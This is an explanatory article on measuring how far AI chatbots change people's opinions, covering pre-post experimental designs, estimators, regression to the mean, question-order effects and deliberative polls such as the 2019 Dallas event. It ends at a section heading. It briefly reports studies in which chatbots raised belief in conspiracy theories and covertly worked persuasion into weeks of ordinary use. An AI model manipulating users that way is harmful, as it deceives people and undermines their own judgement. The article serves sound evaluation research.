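# Measuring AI persuasion with deliberative polls, panels and debate audiences

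## What it means to measure a change of mind

Persuasion is the deliberate attempt to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now attempt it in conversation with their users. To measure how well they succeed, researchers use a pre-post design, in which the same people answer the same question before and after an experience, in this case a conversation with the model. Pollsters, election researchers and debate organisers used such designs long before chatbots existed.

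Take one participant. She rates a policy, say a higher minimum wage, at 40 on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support). She spends ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for the policy, and then rates it at 52. It is tempting to conclude that the chatbot moved her by 12 percentage points. (A percentage point, or pp, is one point on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement, or one per cent of people when researchers compare shares.)

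The gap between her two answers has other possible causes. People often give different numbers on two occasions even when nothing has happened in between. Political scientists have argued about the reason since the 1960s. Some hold that many citizens have no settled view of most policies and answer from whatever comes to mind, while others hold that vague questions make steady opinions look unsteady. Rating the policy the first time may also have prompted her to think about it. Or she may have guessed that the researchers hoped for a change and given them one, which is called a demand effect. The act of chatting can also matter, whatever the subject. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares the influence of chatbots with that of organised public deliberation, and six of its twelve topics concerned relations between people and chatbots. Its designers thought it plausible that talking to a chatbot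 about anything would shift opinions on those six.

To credit the chatbot with any effect, we need to know the rating she would have given at that same moment without hearing the case. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, describe this problem in the standard language of causal inference. Each person has two potential answers, one with the treatment (here, the persuasive conversation) and one without it, and the effect on that person is the difference between them. We can observe only one of the two. Sometimes the other is easy to infer. In their example, a skydiver who lands alive under a parachute would almost certainly have died without it. It is harder to infer what someone's opinion would have been. If our participant would have drifted up to 55 on her own, the chatbot left her rating of the policy three points lower than it would have been.

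Researchers get around this by comparing groups rather than trying to measure the effect on each individual. Suppose they recruit a thousand people and randomly assign half to talk to the persuasive chatbot and half to a control group that does not hear the case. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start in age, politics, mood and how readily their opinions drift, as well as in traits nobody thought to record. If the treated group's average then goes from 40 to 52 while the control group's goes from 40 to 45, five of the twelve points would have come anyway. The remaining seven are the persuasive effect, which is the difference in average opinion after treatment between people randomly assigned to persuasion and people randomly assigned to a control. Chance can still leave small groups somewhat unequal, which makes the estimate less precise. Without random assignment,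 the comparison would be much less reliable, because undecided people might choose the persuasive chatbot and might have moved more in any case.

The control group's activity determines what the comparison measures. In *DeliberationBench*, three quarters of the participants discussed the topic under study with a chatbot, and a quarter had a short chat with it about travel. The travel group is an active control, a comparison group that does something similar but irrelevant. Because both groups talked to a machine, the difference between them excludes the effect of that novelty, which it would include if the control group didn't use AI.

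### Attitudes, beliefs, intentions and behaviour

"Changing someone's mind" can mean several things that a questionnaire has to distinguish. An attitude is an evaluation, meaning how far a person is for or against something. A belief is what the person takes to be true. An intention is a plan to act, and behaviour is the act itself. A voter can believe that a congestion charge would clear the streets but still dislike it, and can intend to vote against it but then not vote.

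Most research on AI persuasion measures only attitudes. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled twelve comparisons between AI and human persuaders. One measured behaviour and one measured an intention. The researchers classed the other ten as measuring attitudes, although two of these only asked people how effective the message seemed.

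How much is lost by measuring only attitudes depends on the purpose. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, a 2021 review of 317 studies, found that the relative effectiveness of messages is very similar whether researchers look at attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This is good evidence for using attitudes to choose between two messages, but weaker evidence for using a seven-point shift in attitude to predict what people will do. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories, but only the arguments against a conspiracy made much difference to the mock social media posts participants wrote. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, changed one political opinion by experiment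 and found that related opinions need not follow, even among people whose views normally go together. If the aim is to raise donations, it is better to measure them directly, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did in the last experiment of *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, which measured real money raised for Save the Children.

### Why not simply ask people?

A cheaper method is to ask participants whether they changed their minds. Pollsters often do this. Graham and Coppock documented nearly 200 such questions in American polls from 2017 and 2018. In one poll, a firm asked 575 registered voters in Alabama whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, the Republican candidate for the Senate, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29 per cent answered "more likely". Some commentators were appalled, but Moore's supporters probably chose that answer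 to show that they supported him anyway, since the question gave them no other way to do so.

In response substitution, people answer a question about change by reporting where they stand. Graham and Coppock tested this idea by letting some participants state their level of support first, and the exaggerated reports of change shrank. They also compared self-reports with the results of randomised experiments on the same information. In 12 of 20 comparisons, the balance of "more" over "less" answers had the opposite sign to the experimental effect. The later *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects several other details of the article but leaves this count unchanged. Graham and Coppock's alternative asks people for their present opinion and then for the opinion they would have held without the information. It got the sign wrong in 3 of 20 cases, but they stress that it measures what people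 believe about their own change, and people are sometimes mistaken about that.

Ratings of how convincing a message seems are a further step away from the persuasive effect. Campaign designers use them to pretest advertisements. The meta-analysis *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* found a correlation of .41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude across 40 cases (0 would mean no relation, 1 a perfect one) and concluded that such judgements have value. But a correlation like this can be calculated across people, in which case it means that those who rate an advertisement highly also tend to favour its cause. That can be true of both strong and weak advertisements, and may only mean that supporters enjoy hearing their side. It does not show which advertisement changes more minds. Similarly, a chatbot that participants describe as compelling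 may not have changed anyone's mind.

### Three older designs

James Fishkin, an American political scientist, proposed the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly, which ordinary polls do not measure. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire before seeing any material. The participants then meet, usually over a long weekend, with briefing papers that an advisory committee of differing views has checked for balance. They talk in small moderated groups, put questions to panels of competing experts, and answer the same questionnaire again confidentially. They do not have to reach a common decision. One such event, held in Dallas in September 2019, brought together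 526 registered voters, while a control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions without the briefing or discussions. Because participants hear from many people and read balanced material, the method measures the effect of the whole event on their opinions, not the effect of a single persuader.

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld introduced the panel, a group that researchers survey repeatedly, to election research. In 1940 he and his colleagues interviewed about 600 residents of Erie County, Ohio, month after month through the presidential campaign to see how voters make up their minds. If support for a candidate is 50 per cent in both May and October, perhaps nobody moved, or perhaps a tenth of the voters switched in each direction. Researchers can tell which happened only if they interview the same people again. Each round of questions is called a wave, and the loss of participants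 between waves is called attrition. Lazarsfeld also reserved comparison groups for a single later interview, in case repeated questioning was changing the answers. People in this sort of panel encounter newspapers, speeches and arguments at home as they normally would, which makes the study realistic but also makes it hard to tell which of these influences changed their minds.

Student societies such as the Oxford Union have long settled debates by a vote at the end, which mostly reflects what the audience thought when it came in. Intelligence Squared, a company that began staging public debates in London in 2002, popularized a version in which the audience votes on the motion both before and after. In its American offshoot, the side that gained more support won. The format is meant to pick a winner and entertain the audience, but it also lets people hear a capable opponent with equal time,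 which chatbot experiments usually leave out. A participant who talks to one persuasive chatbot has one-sided exposure, meaning she hears the case for a position but no reply to it.

### Who wants the numbers

AI developers have a regulatory reason to measure persuasion. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing, as Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) note in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes an exploratory threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways reasonably expected to cause severe harm. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. *Protecting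 people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports nine studies by Google's safety researchers, with over 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The studies measured participants' attitudes, randomly assigned them to an AI or a non-AI condition, measured their attitudes again and then looked at their behaviour.

Public institutes have a broader concern. Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, start by observing that societies settle many decisions through contests of persuasion, and that conversational AI is now part of these contests.

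OpenAI has been less enthusiastic about testing before release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the company's main process for tracking dangerous capabilities and left it to rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. One critic told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception looked like a mistake as models grew more persuasive, while an unnamed safety researcher thought the change reasonable, partly because the risk is so difficult to evaluate before deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but the company still holds that monitoring after release may be the better tool. Monitoring can catch an influence campaign but cannot measure how far the campaign moved its readers, because that requires a comparison with people who did not see it.

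The choice of test also matters. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran the same fifteen models through nine automated persuasion tests, most of which replace the human participant with another AI model or an automatic judge. Seven different models came first on at least one test, and the average correlation between rankings across the eight reliable tests was only 0.25. Some of the disagreement arose because models refused manipulative tasks, so a low score could reflect unwillingness rather than inability.

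### What an evaluator has to establish

Studies measure opinion change on different scales, so researchers often convert results into standard deviation (SD) units by dividing the effect by the spread of opinions. The converted effect is still hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the effect of human persuaders. Hölbling and colleagues, whose literature search ended in May 2025, found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. A year later, Hackenburg and colleagues found that newer systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters.

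Random assignment keeps drift and outside events from biasing the comparison between groups, but the measured difference may still not be a real change of mind. Participants in the treated group can see which view the chatbot is arguing for, so they may be more likely than the control group to give the answers they think are expected, which is called a demand effect.

A change of mind measured a minute after a conversation may be gone in a month. To find out whether it lasts, researchers must survey the same people again, and enough of them must come back. Researchers call the share of the immediate effect that remains "retention".

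A change of mind can also be measured by whether it survives opposition. Campaigns have two sides, and people persuaded by a chatbot may later hear the other side's reply. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, chatbots increased belief in a conspiracy theory, and later corrections reversed the effect.

Study participants talk to the persuader because that is their task, so an effect measured in a study may not mean that AI persuasion reaches people elsewhere. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found an effect of 0.36 SD from one openly persuasive conversation and 0.034 SD from a chatbot that covertly worked its arguments into eight weeks of ordinary use. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies.

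The last question is whether the influence is legitimate, which an opinion scale doesn't measure. It records a ten-point shift towards a falsehood the same way as a ten-point shift towards the truth. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons that they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. To apply a test like that, an evaluator needs the transcripts as well as the ratings.

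## How before-and-after answers become an estimate

A randomised persuasion experiment that measures opinion twice produces four averages: the treated group's rating before the conversation (T1) and after it (T2), and the control group's ratings at the same two times (C1 and C2). Researchers combine these averages in four common ways, which can give different results. Suppose the treated group's average moves from 41 to 52 on the 0 to 100 scale and the control group's from 39 to 45. By chance, the people assigned to the persuasive chatbot were slightly more favourable at the start.

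| Estimator | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw change | T2 − T1 | 11 |
| Post-only difference | T2 − C2 | 7 |
| Difference in changes | (T2 − T1) − (C2 − C1) | 5 |
| Regression adjustment | (T2 − C2) − b(T1 − C1) | 5.4 if b = 0.8 |

The raw change is a correct estimate only if opinions would otherwise have stayed the same, but the control group's six-point rise shows they would have changed anyway.

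The post-only difference doesn't use the earlier answers, so researchers can calculate it even if they never collected any. It relies on random assignment, on participants not influencing one another, and on the two groups not losing different kinds of people. Under these conditions it is unbiased, so it would be right on average if researchers repeated the experiment many times. In any single experiment, it includes any starting difference between the groups that arose by chance, which here is two points.

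The difference in changes subtracts the full gap between the two groups' starting answers. With random assignment, the groups would, on average, have changed by the same amount without the treatment. Researchers also use this estimate when they cannot assign people at random, but then they have to assume that the changes would have been equal.

Regression adjustment subtracts part of the head start. The researcher fits the equation

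later answer = a + τ × treated + b × earlier answer + error

where "treated" is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for everyone else. The estimate of the persuasive effect is τ. The slope b is the part of a one-point difference between two people's earlier answers that remains, on average, in their later ones. If b is 0, the formula in the table reduces to the post-only difference, and if b is 1, it becomes the difference in changes. In a large randomised experiment the estimate is sound even if a straight line describes the relation between the two answers poorly. But regression adjustment and the difference in changes both need an assumption that the post-only design avoids: that giving an earlier answer does not alter how people respond to the persuasion.

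Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, used regression adjustment in an experiment with 616 people in the UK. Participants rated on an 11-point scale whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Most then spoke aloud with a chatbot for about ten minutes, while the control group recorded a short statement of their own views. Compared with the control group, a chatbot told to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough moved opinion 0.96 points towards its position, and one told to maintain the opposite moved opinion 0.38 points the other way. In the group that heard the "too far" case, the raw averages before and after differed only modestly, so the raw change alone would have understated the effect found by comparison with the control group.

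### The gain in precision

People's opinions differ from one another far more than a conversation changes them. On a 0 to 100 scale, opinions might have a standard deviation of 30 points when the persuasive effect is only 3. All of that spread is noise when researchers compare groups only on their opinions after the conversation. Knowing each person's starting opinion lets researchers remove much of it.

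How much noise the earlier answers can remove depends on r, the correlation between people's earlier and later answers within a group. If both answers have the same variance, σ², the variance of a person's change is σ² + σ² − 2rσ², or 2(1 − r)σ². Using changes therefore multiplies the variance of the post-only difference by 2(1 − r). Regression adjustment multiplies it by 1 − r², because the earlier answer accounts for a share r² of the variance in the later one. The first multiplier exceeds the second by (1 − r)², which is never negative, so regression is at least as precise except in very small samples. When r is below 0.5, using changes is less precise than using the post-only difference, because the earlier answer adds more noise than it removes.

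These multipliers carry straight over to sample size. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a post-only experiment needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD ÷ effect)²

people in each group. For an effect of 3 points and an SD of 30, that comes to about 1,570.

| Correlation r | People per group, using changes | People per group, using regression |
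|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,198 | 1,429 |
| 0.5 | 1,570 | 1,178 |
| 0.7 | 942 | 801 |
| 0.9 | 314 | 299 |
| 0.94 | 189 | 183 |

The last row uses the correlation that Frantzi and colleagues found in their control group. At that correlation, asking one extra question reduces the number of people needed in each group by nearly 1,400. An evaluator shouldn't count on saving that many. The control group had heard no argument, and a persuasive conversation that moves some people more than others lowers the correlation among those who hear it. The control group also answered the two questions only minutes apart, and answers given weeks apart would normally be less correlated.

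Estimates from survey experiments are more modest but still large. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, encouraged political scientists to ask their outcome questions twice. They calculated that a study that needs about 1,000 respondents to detect an effect of 0.2 SD with a post-only design needs between 200 and 600 if it also asks beforehand. Diaz and Rossiter (2026), in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design*, point out that these savings depend on the change of design not reducing the sample. A longer questionnaire costs money and may lose some participants. If answers before and after correlate at 0.94, a researcher could lose most of the sample and still gain precision, but at 0.3, losing a tenth of it would cancel the gain.

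### Regression to the mean

Researchers who study persuasion often recruit only opponents of a policy, since supporters have little left to be persuaded of. Suppose the population averages 50 and a study takes people who answered 20. Suppose also that the question has a reliability of 0.8, which means that 80 per cent of the variance in answers comes from steady differences between people and the rest from passing moods, misreadings and slips of the mouse. When these people answer again, with no persuasion in between, their expected average is

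50 + 0.8 × (20 − 50) = 26.

The people who answered 20 rise six points because the researchers selected them by that answer. Some have a settled view of 20, some are nearer 30 and answered low that day, and some are nearer 10 and answered high. In a population centred on 50, more people are near 30 than near 10, so more of the group erred downwards than upwards. When they answer again, their new errors average out and the group's average rises. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

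If the group then talks to a chatbot and rises to 33, the raw change is 13 points, but only seven of those points come from persuasion, because a control group that also started at 20 would drift to 26 without the chatbot. The same drift can make a useless treatment appear to moderate opinions. People who started at 80 would fall to 74 while those who started at 20 rose to 26, so a chart of raw changes would suggest that the conversation had brought the two groups closer together. To claim that a chatbot works best on its strongest opponents, a study must therefore compare them with equally strong opponents in the control group.

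Without random assignment, the difference in changes can be wrong where regression adjustment is right, and vice versa. Suppose a chatbot has no effect. If a researcher gives it to people who answered 20 and compares them with the general population, whose average is 50, the treated group drifts to 26 and the difference in changes shows a false effect of 6 points. Regression with a slope of 0.8 correctly gives zero. Suppose instead that people choose whether to use the chatbot, and that those who use it have settled opinions averaging 60, while those who decline average 40. Neither average moves, so the difference in changes is correctly zero, but regression subtracts only 16 points of the 20-point starting gap and reports a false effect of 4. Statisticians call this disagreement Lord's paradox, after Frederic Lord, who described it in 1967. The right method depends on why the groups started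 apart, which can't be determined from the answers alone.

### Random error and the ends of the scale

In a randomised experiment, random errors in people's answers make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. They also shrink effects expressed in SD units, because they increase the SD. If half the variance in answers is error, an observed SD of 30 points corresponds to an SD of about 21 points in settled opinion, so a shift of 3 points is reported as 0.10 SD when it is 0.14 SD of settled opinion. Two studies can therefore report different effects for the same shift only because one used a noisier question.

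Averaging several questions on the same subject reduces the error. If four questions each have a reliability of 0.5 and their errors are independent, their average has a reliability of 0.8. But asking four times before the conversation may fix people in their positions. For this reason, Frantzi and colleagues asked a single question and put it alongside two others on social media and climate change to make it less conspicuous.

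The scale also limits how much change a study can record. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by at most five points, however good the argument. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, found this ceiling effect when they asked Americans whether the government should negotiate lower drug prices. About 95 per cent were in favour before hearing any argument, and telling people that negotiation could save them money hardly changed that figure, so the experiment cannot show whether the argument was weak or excellent. An evaluator who compares two chatbots should therefore have them argue the same side of the same issues, because a chatbot given less popular positions has more room to look persuasive.

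The limits of a scale can also make some people seem easier to persuade than others. In the experiment on feminism, the chatbot that argued feminism has not gone far enough had larger effects on participants who initially disagreed with that view. Some difference of this kind is bound to appear, because participants already at the "not far enough" end of the scale could not move further. But the results stayed largely the same when Frantzi and colleagues left out people with extreme opinions, and when they used a statistical model designed for scales with fixed ends, so the limit is unlikely to account for the main effects.

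### Whether asking first changes the effect

Asking people for an opinion may change it. The first question can prime them, bringing certain considerations to mind before they encounter the argument. They may also be reluctant to contradict a view they stated a few minutes earlier, which would make the persuasion look weaker. Being asked again may suggest that they ought to reconsider, or hint at what the study is about, and either could make the persuasion look stronger.

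Asking people the question beforehand biases the estimate only if it changes how they respond to the persuasion. If it raises everyone's later answer by two points, the control group's answers rise too, and the difference between the groups stays the same.

The American psychologist Richard Solomon described the direct test in 1949. His four-group design assigns people at random both to treatment or control and to answering the question twice or only at the end. The averages in the final round might look like this:

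| | Persuasive chatbot | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Asked before and after | 52 | 45 |
| Asked only after | 52 | 43 |

The persuasive effect is 7 points among people who answered twice and 9 among those who answered once, so asking first reduced it by 2 points. In the control column, asking first raised answers by 2 points without any persuasion. In general, the researcher subtracts the bottom row's effect from the top row's, and a result of zero means that the early question did not distort the estimate.

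This test needs a very large sample because the quantity being estimated is a small difference between two differences. Suppose the true effect is 3 points and asking first reduces it by a fifth. With an SD of 30 and a correlation of 0.94, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the reduction requires about 44,000 people in each of the four groups. A small experiment that finds no difference between the designs is therefore very weak evidence that asking first leaves the effect unchanged.

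Clifford and colleagues made such comparisons in six studies, using student samples and opt-in internet panels. They found that repeating questions tended to give the same results as the usual design, with much greater precision, and they recommended asking twice whenever possible. Many researchers followed the advice, and by January 2025 at least 88 studies had cited the article to justify their designs.

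Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) reached a different conclusion about bias in a much larger partial replication, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. They ran six experiments on 13,163 American adults from three survey panels. Everyone took part in all six, with opinion measured once in two experiments, chosen at random for each person, and twice in the other four. Three of the experiments had Solomon's four groups. In one of these, the treatment was the information that foreign aid takes up about 1 per cent of the federal budget. Among members of the panel that recruits by random sampling, this raised support for foreign aid by 8.9 points on a 0 to 100 scale when support was measured only afterwards, and by 6.5 points when it was also measured beforehand.

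Six experiments in three panels gave 18 comparisons, and the effect was smaller with repeated questions in 16 of them. Only five of those reductions were statistically significant on their own, which helps explain why smaller studies had missed the pattern. Overall, asking twice shrank the effect by 20 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 11.5 to 28.5 per cent). The journal version, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* by Jordan, Trexler and Ollerenshaw, appeared in 2026. Liu and Zhang describe its finding in the same terms in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026).

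Jordan and colleagues nevertheless agree that researchers should usually ask twice. Asking twice cut the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, by a median of 49 per cent. To compare that gain with the bias, they simulated experiments with a true effect of 0.2 SD. With about 400 respondents, the post-only estimate was off by 0.079 SD on average, and the repeated-question estimate by 0.052. With about 1,600 respondents, the average errors were almost equal, at 0.040 and 0.041. In larger samples the post-only design should do better, because adding respondents reduces noise but not bias.

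How much a 20 per cent reduction matters to an evaluator of AI models depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If asking first shrinks the effects of two chatbots in the same proportion, their ranking stays the same. The reduction matters more when an effect is compared with a threshold for dangerous persuasion, since a true effect of 8.75 points would appear as 7. The figure may not apply to chatbots, because the treatments were short statements and changes of wording. A ten-minute conversation could make people forget their earlier answer or make them more conscious of it.

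### What might cause the distortion

If people were sticking to their earlier answers, more survey material between the two questions might help them forget those answers, making the measured effects larger. Jordan and colleagues randomly varied the distance between the questions and found that effects instead became very slightly smaller as it grew. Most people finished the surveys in under ten minutes, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about asking the first question days or weeks earlier.

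People remembered their own answers poorly. In the three experiments with separate treatment and control groups, about 30 per cent of answers changed between the two questions. Of the people whose answers had changed, half said their opinion was about the same and another 11 per cent reported a change in the wrong direction. The shrinkage was 54 per cent among participants who correctly described their own change, or lack of it, and 2 per cent among the rest. This fits the idea that people who remember an answer try to stay consistent with it. But the researchers asked about change after the treatment, and the treatment affected how many people answered correctly. The two groups being compared were therefore not formed at random, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

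Questions about other things can also prime people. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) gives the example of asking about party loyalty before showing a political message, which may lead people to judge the message as partisans. If the question comes after the message instead, the message may change the answer, and researchers who compare loyal and less loyal partisans may be comparing groups that the message helped to form. The order seems to matter little in practice. The paper cites an experiment by Albertson and Jessee in which it had little effect on the results.

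McDonald and Hanmer found an error in the opposite direction. Some of their participants read one argument, or none, and answered once. Others answered three times: before reading anything, after reading an argument, and after reading an argument for the other side. Pollsters often use this sort of sequence to test several arguments cheaply. People who answered once, after reading that negotiating drug prices could limit access to new medicines, were 23 points less likely than the control group to support negotiation. Among those who answered repeatedly, support fell by 51 points after the same argument, from a large majority to a minority. In a similar experiment on statehood for Washington, D.C., an argument about corrupt local officials lowered support by 2.2 points among people who answered once and by 9.2 points among those who answered repeatedly, although that difference was less certain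 (p = 0.07).

Their explanation is that asking again invites people to revise their answers. Someone with no strong opinion on drug pricing may take being asked again as a request to respond to the argument she has just read, and may find it more pleasant to agree. Consistent with this, political moderates changed their answers more than strong liberals and conservatives did.

The conflict with Jordan and colleagues arises partly because the studies use different estimators. McDonald and Hanmer's 51 points are a raw change from the same people's earlier answers, with no control group that answered repeatedly without reading the arguments. In the three experiments by Jordan and colleagues that had separate groups, the control group also answered twice, so the comparison removed any effect of repetition alone. In a chatbot study, though, a person who has just heard ten minutes of argument has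 an obvious reason to think that the researchers want a fresh answer, while someone who has been chatting about travel does not. If so, the treated group is prompted more strongly to revise its answers, and a control group cannot fully correct for that. Even the direction of the distortion is therefore uncertain for persuasive conversations, and a Solomon design with a real chatbot is the way to settle it.

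### When each person receives both conditions

Some researchers go further and give every participant both the treatment and the control, one after the other, with half of them taking the treatment first. This within-subject design is very precise when the earlier condition leaves no trace. In a typical example, people say how much the government should spend on "welfare" and then on "assistance to the poor", or answer in the reverse order. Liu and Zhang show what happens when there is a trace. Let δ be the carryover into the second round among people who began with the control, minus the carryover among those who began with the treatment. If τ is the true effect, averaging over both rounds gives

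τ + δ/2.

The estimate is therefore correct if carryover is equal in the two orders, even if it is not zero. Equal carryover is unlikely in persuasion studies, because persuasion is meant to have a lasting effect. Suppose a chatbot raises support by 8 points and the change lasts through the session. People who talk to it first are still 8 points higher after the control conversation, so their answers after the two conversations do not differ. People who talk to it second show the full 8-point difference. The average is 4 points, half of the true effect. Researchers can avoid this by using a different issue for each conversation, provided that arguments about one do not affect opinions on the other.

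A test for unequal carryover is an unreliable way to decide whether to combine the two rounds. Liu and Zhang show that, under plausible conditions, the test has less power than the ordinary comparison using the first round alone. A study large enough to make the test trustworthy can therefore usually detect the treatment effect without the second round. In one example, they took data from Clifford and colleagues' experiment on welfare spending and lowered some of the second-round answers by 0.2 points on a three-point scale, and the test still did not detect a problem. They advise researchers to argue from the design that carryover should be equal, and to report how unequal it would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

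## How deliberative polls measure opinion change

The treatment in a deliberative poll is far larger than the short texts and conversations in the experiments described so far. Researchers can calculate its effect with the same formulas, but they have more trouble identifying what caused it.

The 2019 Dallas event, called America in One Room, followed the full procedure. The organisers took most of their topics from a survey of what the public hoped presidential candidates would discuss, and settled on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They listed 47 specific proposals on these topics that candidates or other policy makers were promoting, and briefly set out the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each one. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan advisory committee checked the text. According to Stanford University's Deliberative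 Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, the booklet containing these arguments also included background analysis. Participants saw the same arguments in short videos.

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the participants from its standing panel of Americans, which it builds by random sampling. Participants rated every proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before they saw any of the material, so any change in their later answers includes the effect of what they learned from reading it.

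In Dallas the organisers assigned people at random to groups of about 13, and each group stayed together from Thursday to Sunday. Ninety-minute group discussions alternated with sessions for the whole assembly. The moderators, who were trained to hide their own views, worked through the arguments in the booklet and asked for others. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts with opposing views, and could send factual queries to neutral checkers. Nobody voted on any proposal, even by a show of hands, whereas citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries, which also bring members of the public together to deliberate, usually work towards a joint recommendation. All but three participants completed the final questionnaire.

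### What changed in Dallas

Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on 26 proposals that split the parties sharply. On each, at least 15 per cent of Democrats were at one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans were at the other, and most people in each party who had an opinion were on the same side as their party's extreme group. The table gives average ratings for some of the largest shifts and for one proposal on which the parties did not converge.

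| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 |
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 |
| Cut corporate tax from 21 to 15 per cent | 2.5 → 1.6 | 5.8 → 3.5 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
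| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |

The percentage of supporters changed just as much. Republican support for sending undocumented immigrants home fell from 79 to 40 per cent, and Republican support for the trade agreement rose from 23 to 62 per cent. Democratic support for the bond for newborns, a centrepiece of one Democratic candidate's campaign, fell from 62 to 21 per cent. The control group's opinions hardly changed over the same period.

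The average positions of the two parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. The change was statistically significant compared with the control group on 20. That count includes the trade agreement, where the gap did not narrow significantly but both parties ended up in favour. The gap can narrow without people moving to the centre. On refugees, Democrats became more opposed to cuts, and the gap narrowed because Republicans moved further in the same direction. On corporate tax, both parties turned against the cut.

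Participants who started at 0 or 10 came closer together on all 26 proposals. Regression to the mean would produce some of that movement. Democrats who gave 10 to protecting immigrants who arrived as children averaged 9.8 after the weekend, a change that a few careless answers could produce. Republicans who gave 0 to the trade agreement averaged 5.0 afterwards, which is much harder to explain as error. The difference from the control group also remained significant on all 26 proposals.

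People also felt more warmly towards the other party. On a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19.5 to 32.6, while in the control group it fell by 0.7, a difference of 13.8 points. Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20.2 to 34.6, or 14.9 points more than in the control group. Ratings of people's own party moved by less than three points. The increase was largest among participants with the most extreme policy views. Among Republicans who had given extreme answers to at least 16 of the polarised questions, ratings of Democrats rose by 24 points, but there were only ten people in this group, and their ratings had started at 5 out of 100 and so could hardly have fallen.

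Ten months later, most of the change in policy opinions had disappeared. But the immediate result has recurred at later events. NORC's *America in One Room* describes a 2021 online event on climate and energy, with more than 900 participants, where opinions converged similarly.

### Who came, and what the weekend itself did

NORC recruited the control group from the same panel, but the two groups differed before the event, according to data in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024). The control group had a higher share of people with no education beyond high school (by 11 percentage points), homeowners (by 9 points) and white people (by 8 points). It was also a third of a point more conservative on a 0 to 10 scale built from the 26 polarised questions. Randomly dividing people who had all agreed to travel would almost never produce so many gaps of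 this size, so it is safer to treat the study as a comparison of similar groups than as a randomised experiment.

That leaves room for self-selection. People willing to spend a weekend talking politics might have been about to change their minds anyway. This could explain a small shift, but it is very unlikely to explain a 39-point rise in support for a trade agreement when similar people who stayed at home hardly moved. The 2024 article found no significant difference between the groups on five of seven questions about general political knowledge, and almost none in how they regarded people who strongly disagreed with them. I trust the smallest changes less, such as an average shift of 0.13 points on the environment, because a slight difference in the kind of people who came could produce one.

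Self-selection could also make the effect look more general than it is. Participants may have been unusually open to persuasion, in which case the event did change their minds but would have had less effect on people who declined to come. A control group cannot settle this, because it shows what participants would have thought without the event, not how other people would have responded to it.

A separate difficulty is that the control group stayed at home, so the comparison measures the effect of the arguments together with that of the hotel, the media attention and three days of friendly treatment. Fishkin and colleagues count some of this as part of the mechanism. They designed the groups to give everyone equal status and a shared task, conditions under which earlier research found that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice. But participants' median rating of the event was close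 to 10 out of 10, and after a weekend of practising mutual respect they also knew which answers about the other party would please their hosts. The thermometer results are more exposed to this demand effect than the policy results, because participants had no cue from the programme about which side of a trade agreement to favour.

### Taking the treatment apart in New Haven

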